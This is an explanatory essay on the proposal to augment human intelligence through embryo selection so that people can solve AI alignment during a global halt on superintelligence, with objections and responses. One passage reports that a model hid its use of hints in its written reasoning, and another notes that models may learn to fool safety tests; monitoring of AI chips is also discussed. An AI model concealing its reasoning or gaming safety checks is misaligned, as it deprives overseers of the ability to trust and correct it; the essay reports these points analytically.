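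Even if the service were free, it would not work equally well for everyone. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by the group that led the 2019 study, warns that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. In Herasight's own data, its score was about 66% as strong among African Americans, and 59% as strong among East Asian Americans, as among people with European ancestry. If a white couple gained 5 points, a black couple with the same number of embryos would gain about 3.3. Larger studies in other populations could fix this.

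Selecting for one trait can also change others. Karavani and colleagues warn that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia, so parents who select for IQ might unintentionally raise those risks. Herasight's researchers looked for such effects in about 6,000 American children and found that those with higher scores had, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. This is reassuring about autism, though the company has an interest in the answer, and the children were too young to show much about anorexia. We can't infer much from either result about a gain of 50 points.

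Many people object to raising human intelligence, however large the gain, because of the history of eugenics. In the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and officials often used intelligence tests to decide who was "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder disabled patients.

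Supporters reply that parents who choose an embryo freely are doing something very different, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents ought to choose the child who can expect the best life. I agree that the difference is large, but the safety argument weakens it. A couple who refuse augmentation harm nobody else if it is only for their own benefit, but they endanger everyone if it is supposed to protect humanity from extinction. A government that believed refusal endangered everyone would have a reason to press couples to accept. It could start with free treatment and advertising, and later offer better school places or cheaper insurance to families who accepted.

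tsvibt wants access to be open, not compulsory, which makes uptake depend on what parents want. In surveys from 2004 to 2015 cited in *Iterated embryo selection*, between 13% and 28% of people approved of choosing embryos for intelligence. Those surveys are old, and approving of something for other people is different from having IVF to get it.

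## The proposal to augment people before building superintelligence

Augmented children born in the 2030s would be too young to help with an AI system built before about 2050. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, propose that governments first halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. This would give biologists time to produce people clever enough to solve alignment.

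*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the supplement, says that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. It says augmentation also can't run alongside AI development, because even augmented researchers would need years or decades and would lose a race. It adds that people who dislike augmentation can still support the halt and argue about augmentation later. But the first augmented children will take about 25 years to grow up, so each year spent putting off that argument adds a year to the halt.

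Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "very uncertain" whether the plan would work in practice. They want governments and donors to invest in several ways forward, and they currently think augmentation is the most promising of these.

### Four premises

Their case depends on four claims:

1. Alignment can probably be solved, but today's researchers are nowhere near solving it, and they may get only one attempt.
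2. An AI system able to solve it for them would already be dangerous.
3. Augmented people would start with ordinary human motives.
4. The halt can last until those people have grown up and done the work.

Many researchers at AI companies reject the first claim and expect to improve their safety methods with each new system. But tsvibt, who spent about a decade on alignment, writes in *New cause area* that putting more resources into it "basically doesn't help at the moment". His view isn't independent of Yudkowsky and Soares's, since he did much of that work at their institute and gives "Yudkowsky says so" as one of his reasons for thinking augmentation would help.

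The second claim responds to the hope that AI systems will do alignment research for us. Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers have no correct answers to train such a system on, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. They also say that a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers must be clever enough to be dangerous. The latter argument treats ability as a single quantity, but AI systems are often much better at some tasks than others, as with chess programs that can beat every human player but pose no threat.

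The difficulty of checking solutions is a better argument, but it applies to augmented people too. If ordinary researchers can't tell whether an AI system's solution is sound, they can't tell whether a much smarter person's is either. They would have to trust that person, so the case for relying on people instead of machines depends heavily on the third premise.

### Knowing when a solution will fail

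Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want augmented researchers to be better at knowing when they are wrong. Alchemists often believed they had found out how to turn lead into gold, which physicists can now do a few atoms at a time. The alchemists couldn't tell the difference between believing they knew how and actually knowing, and Yudkowsky and Soares think today's alignment researchers can't either. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of the supplement, they hope for people clever enough never to expect an engineering project to finish on time and under budget unless it will.

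Suppose, for illustration, that one alignment proposal in 100 would work, and that a researcher approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Only about 8% of the proposals she approves would work. To raise that to 90%, she would have to cut her approval of bad proposals from 10% to about 0.1%. But if she had much better ideas, so that half of her proposals would work, then 90% of those she approved would work even if she were no better at spotting bad ones.

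Evidence about individuals supports the second route more. More intelligent people solve more problems, but experiments by Stanovich and his colleagues suggest they are no better at noticing their own bias. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people far more intelligent than those studied, who might notice their own rationalisations. Nobody knows whether that ability appears at some higher level of intelligence.

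Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example of someone who could reach the right answer from very little evidence. He developed general relativity decades before satellite clocks confirmed it. But his work on gravity also contained mistakes. In 1911 he predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by about half the correct amount, and he corrected the figure in 1915, before anyone had measured it. In 1936 he submitted a paper claiming that gravitational waves do not exist, and an anonymous referee found the error. If the first superintelligence allows only one attempt, Einstein's level is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want people "one or two steps beyond" it, but nobody can say how many steps it would take. The referee's role also suggests that good colleagues can partly make up for a genius's lack of self-criticism.

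### Helping without solving alignment

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the supplement's appeal to biologists and funders, adds that augmented people could reduce the danger even if they never solved alignment. They might design better treaties and professional rules, or speed up medical progress enough to weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

tsvibt's hope that smarter research leaders would recognise the danger, and that many smarter critics would be hard to dismiss, belongs here too. He calls the effect of the critics "Proof by Intimidation". It would work, he argues, even if AI companies recruited some of the less exceptional augmented people, because the others would make it harder for AI researchers to keep up their own morale and one another's.

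Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced. An AI researcher who wants to continue can already side with LeCun. tsvibt's argument therefore works only if nearly all of the cleverest people agree about the danger, which will happen only if it is clear to anyone intelligent enough or if they all make the same mistake.

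### Whom to augment

Yudkowsky and Soares want a large number of augmented researchers, whom they also describe as a "crack team" of supergeniuses. The population's average IQ hardly matters to this plan. If a thousand people gained 100 IQ points each, the world average would rise by about a hundred-thousandth of a point. Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems of trust to be manageable if the people start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

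Those conditions suit adults, who have a record of behaviour, but the methods most likely to produce very large gains work on embryos, which have none. One could augment many embryos and select the kindest people 25 years later, but this would also produce unkind people who are just as intelligent. tsvibt avoids the problem of selection by assuming that anyone who wants augmentation can have it. That is probably more realistic, but it gives up selection as a safeguard, which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on.

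They also think people have a chance of telling who is really kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic". In experiments, people who watch a stranger make a statement correctly judge whether it is a lie only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Years of working with someone reveal much more, but not everything. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow.

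### Beren's objection

Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under his first name, argued in November 2025 that augmented people would be harder to align than AI systems. He imagines laboratories growing embryos in artificial wombs. If each person cost $100,000, ten million people a year would cost a trillion dollars, roughly what companies spend on data centres. Their IQs might reach 300 or more. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so it would need to be confident that they cared about everyone else.

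Beren says we already know that human motives are bad in several ways. People want power, status and pleasure for themselves. Clever sociopaths can plan betrayals and coups while pretending to be loyal, and wealth and power tend to corrupt decent people. He then lists six ways people are harder to inspect and correct than AI systems.

| | AI system | Augmented person |
|---|---|---|
| How it learns | Developers know the learning method, the data and the rewards | Nobody knows how the brain learns, or how genes shape character in detail |
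| Thoughts | Developers can read much of its reasoning without its knowledge | Scans reveal little, and she knows when she is in a scanner |
| Upbringing | Developers choose the training data | She finds her own information and may reject what she is taught |
| Going back | Developers can pause it, copy it or restore an earlier version | Impossible |
| Correction | Developers can adjust the parts that produce bad behaviour | Rewards and punishments are crude |
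| Variation | Exact copies, so developers have to succeed only once | Every person has to turn out well separately |

Experiments on people would also be very slow, since researchers would have to wait about 20 years to see how a child turned out. If a tenth of one generation became brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, society couldn't switch them off. Beren asks whether society would execute them or imprison them for life.

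He also denies that people have special access to human values. In his view, the values we most want AI to have, such as selflessness and cooperation, are mainly cultural. People pass them on through language, so language models can learn them too. Values have also changed so much over the centuries that earlier societies might regard ours as a moral disaster, and he sees no reason why augmented people's values would stay the same. He concludes that if we can't align AI systems, which we have so much control over, we have no hope of aligning augmented people.

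### Whether people are harder to align

Part of the disagreement is about scale. Beren's argument that society would become dependent on augmented people is much stronger for millions of people with IQs of 300 than for a research team slightly cleverer than Einstein. His points about power and deception apply to both.

Beren's table covers how easily we can inspect and correct a mind, but it also matters how much correction the mind needs. Parents raise decent children without understanding how brains work, because human children already tend to feel affection, guilt and sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares call people "pre-aligned" for this reason, and think human and AI motives differ enormously. If people need far less alignment than AIs, Beren's conclusion doesn't follow.

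Some of the control developers have over AI is also weaker than it looks. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Restoring an earlier version helps only if developers notice that something has gone wrong. Beren concedes that if developers keep retraining a system until it seems safe, it may have learned to fool their test.

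The variation in his last row has both a drawback and a benefit. Suppose 5% of the candidates for a research team are dangerous, and screening rejects 90% of those and 20% of the others. About one accepted person in 150 would be dangerous, so a team of 100 would have a 48% chance of including at least one. An AI developer has only one system to get right. But if the developer gets it wrong, every copy is wrong in the same way, whereas a dangerous person on the team would have about 99 colleagues who might stop her.

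The claim that values are cultural applies to augmented people as well as to language models. If people acquire their values from the society around them, an augmented child who grows up in an ordinary family should acquire them too. Language models know a great deal about morality, but a con artist also knows what honesty is. The dispute is about what augmented people and language models would care about, and fluency in moral language is weak evidence of that for either.

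The two failures would probably also differ in severity. A brilliant tyrant would need other people to obey her, couldn't copy herself, and would eventually die. A commenter on *New cause area* fears that unaligned augmented people might be an even greater risk than unaligned AI, but points out that these people would at least be conscious. If an AI system without consciousness replaced everyone, nobody would be left to experience anything good. This difference in severity is a reason to prefer the human risk if the two are equally likely.

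### How far human experience reaches

Supporters reply to Beren that modest genetic gains stay within known human variation. Selection would combine variants that living people already carry, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting people to have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. People with IQs of 150 already exist, and they don't seem to be a separate species with alien desires.

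This is a good reply for gains of 30 or 50 IQ points from the average, but a weaker one for someone beyond Einstein, who by definition is outside known variation. Yudkowsky and Soares call their proposal "modest", but elsewhere in the supplement they want to augment intelligence "quite a lot", which is modest only in comparison with superintelligence. Staying within known variation doesn't guarantee safety either, since it includes von Neumann, who had human motives and wanted to start a nuclear war.

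Going slowly would help, because if each generation were only a little cleverer than the last, people could see how one behaved before creating the next. Beren himself accepts that the birth of the first augmented children would give society 10 to 20 years' warning. But three such generations would take most of a century, and the halt on building superintelligence would have to last that long.

### Overconfidence and loyalty

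tsvibt raises several further worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, without endorsing all of them. People who have always been the cleverest in the room may overestimate their ability to handle AI, stop listening to advice and decide that ordinary rules don't apply to them. The first users may also be unusual. Parents who ignore a taboo to augment their children may be inclined to ignore others, and may press the children to serve their own causes. A government that forces people to accept augmentation might force them to work on AI as well.

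Society's usual ways of keeping people honest might work less well on people with augmented intelligence. Teachers would find it harder to pass on values to children who out-argue them, and investigators would find it harder to catch augmented people lying. If the public persecuted augmented people, some might become bitter or reckless.

He also fears that the first large group might form a close community whose members thought alike. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.03%, but if they share a blind spot, it is still 20%. Outsiders might then take the community's agreement as proof. This possibility is a problem for "Proof by Intimidation", since a unanimous group would be just as intimidating if it were wrong about AI.

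AI companies might recruit augmented people before anyone else did. This is a serious objection to augmentation without a halt to AI development, but under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan there would be no such companies. Their plan faces a different problem later, when somebody has to allow the augmented team to build a superintelligence while forbidding everyone else. That team would have extraordinary power. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people are right to worry about a power grab, but say little about how their "well-designed institution" would prevent one.

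Ordinary people's loyalty could also fail. A critic in the *New cause area* discussion imagines that Bulgarians adopt genetic augmentation and Romanians ban it. He expects, based on history, that the Bulgarians would regard the Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. tsvibt replies that augmented children would vary so much in ability and background that no clear line would separate them from others. He wants the technology to be cheap and widespread, and to arrive first in a liberal, diverse democracy. His reply is reasonable for ordinary parents making different choices, but a team of supergeniuses would be easy to tell apart from everyone else.

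### Whether the halt would hold

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a ban can last forever, because researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would evade the inspectors. They think a permanent ban would probably require draconian control over what people think and do. They also don't want a permanent ban, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they call for strict monitoring and enforcement, and cite treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as partial precedents.

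Others have worked on the halt separately from augmentation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued against building superhuman general-purpose AI in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes how countries could phase in the agreement, locate existing AI chips and monitor them. It says the risks might justify stopping progress for decades.

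Even supporters doubt that monitoring can work for so long. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an article in the magazine Persuasion, warns that within a few years the computing power needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous system now takes 100,000 specialised chips and inspectors can find any group of more than 1,000. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, inspectors could no longer detect such a system after just over four years. For the halt to hold until 2062, when the first strongly augmented people might turn 25, the number could fall by only about 12% a year. A treaty would therefore have to count chips and also restrict research on more efficient methods, which would be much harder to enforce.

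The proposal is also odd in that it responds to humanity's poor handling of dangerous technology, yet begins with a decades-long halt that would be the most demanding arms control agreement in history. The two are consistent, since recognising a danger takes less skill than solving it. But a civilisation that could keep such an agreement for 36 years would already have closed much of the gap between its power and its wisdom.

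### AI tools for reasoning

Some writers would use AI to help today's people think instead of waiting for cleverer people. A tool could check a minister's facts, look for weaknesses in her plan or find terms that two hostile governments might both accept. There is some evidence that this works. In a 2024 experiment on nearly a thousand people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that those who could consult a language model made forecasts about a quarter more accurate than the control group's. Unlike embryo selection, the tools are available now and help adults, and people can stop using them.

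These tools could also make things worse. *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that tools for coordination also help people collude, in the extreme case to shut most of humanity out of power. Whoever has the best forecasts could use them to gain money and influence, and use those to get even better forecasts. The post suggests choosing carefully how to distribute the tools and preferring ones that are harder to misuse.

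A researcher who uses a tool to work on alignment still has to judge whether to trust its output. If she can't tell a sound solution from one that is only plausible, a persuasive assistant may just make her more confident. tsvibt, in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), is open to funding software that helps groups reason and coordinate, but says it would have a "high burden of proof".

The two approaches are compatible. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI designed narrowly for biology might speed up work on augmentation. Tools that helped governments negotiate and monitor a treaty could also make the halt more likely, and the plan requires the halt to begin decades before the augmented people would be needed.

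### Reception in 2026

The idea has attracted a little private money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels donations from Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment" worth $2–4 million, about a tenth of what it planned to distribute in 2026. It expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November. tsvibt is one of the advisers on the grants but does not make the final decisions.

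The fund describes enhancement as a way for people "to keep pace with AI", economically and ecologically. But in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call any attempt to keep up "doomed", because a machine could do whatever an augmented person did, thousands of times faster. They want augmented people to find a way out before the competition begins.

When tsvibt presented augmentation on the EA Forum in March 2026, one critic replied that repeated discussion of eugenics damages the effective altruism movement's work in poor countries and drives away people from groups that have suffered racial oppression. tsvibt answered that he opposes eugenic policies and wants parents to choose for themselves, but conceded that a newcomer might not be able to tell the difference.

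In July, Daniel Kokotajlo's group published a rival plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after about a decade of alignment work. The economy would still double roughly every year. A child born this autumn would be 13 or 14 in 2040, so unaugmented people alive today would have to solve alignment unless somebody learns to augment adults.

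No government or leading AI company seems to have adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal. Sam Altman has invested in embryo editing, but OpenAI, which he runs, is still trying to build the systems that the plan would forbid.
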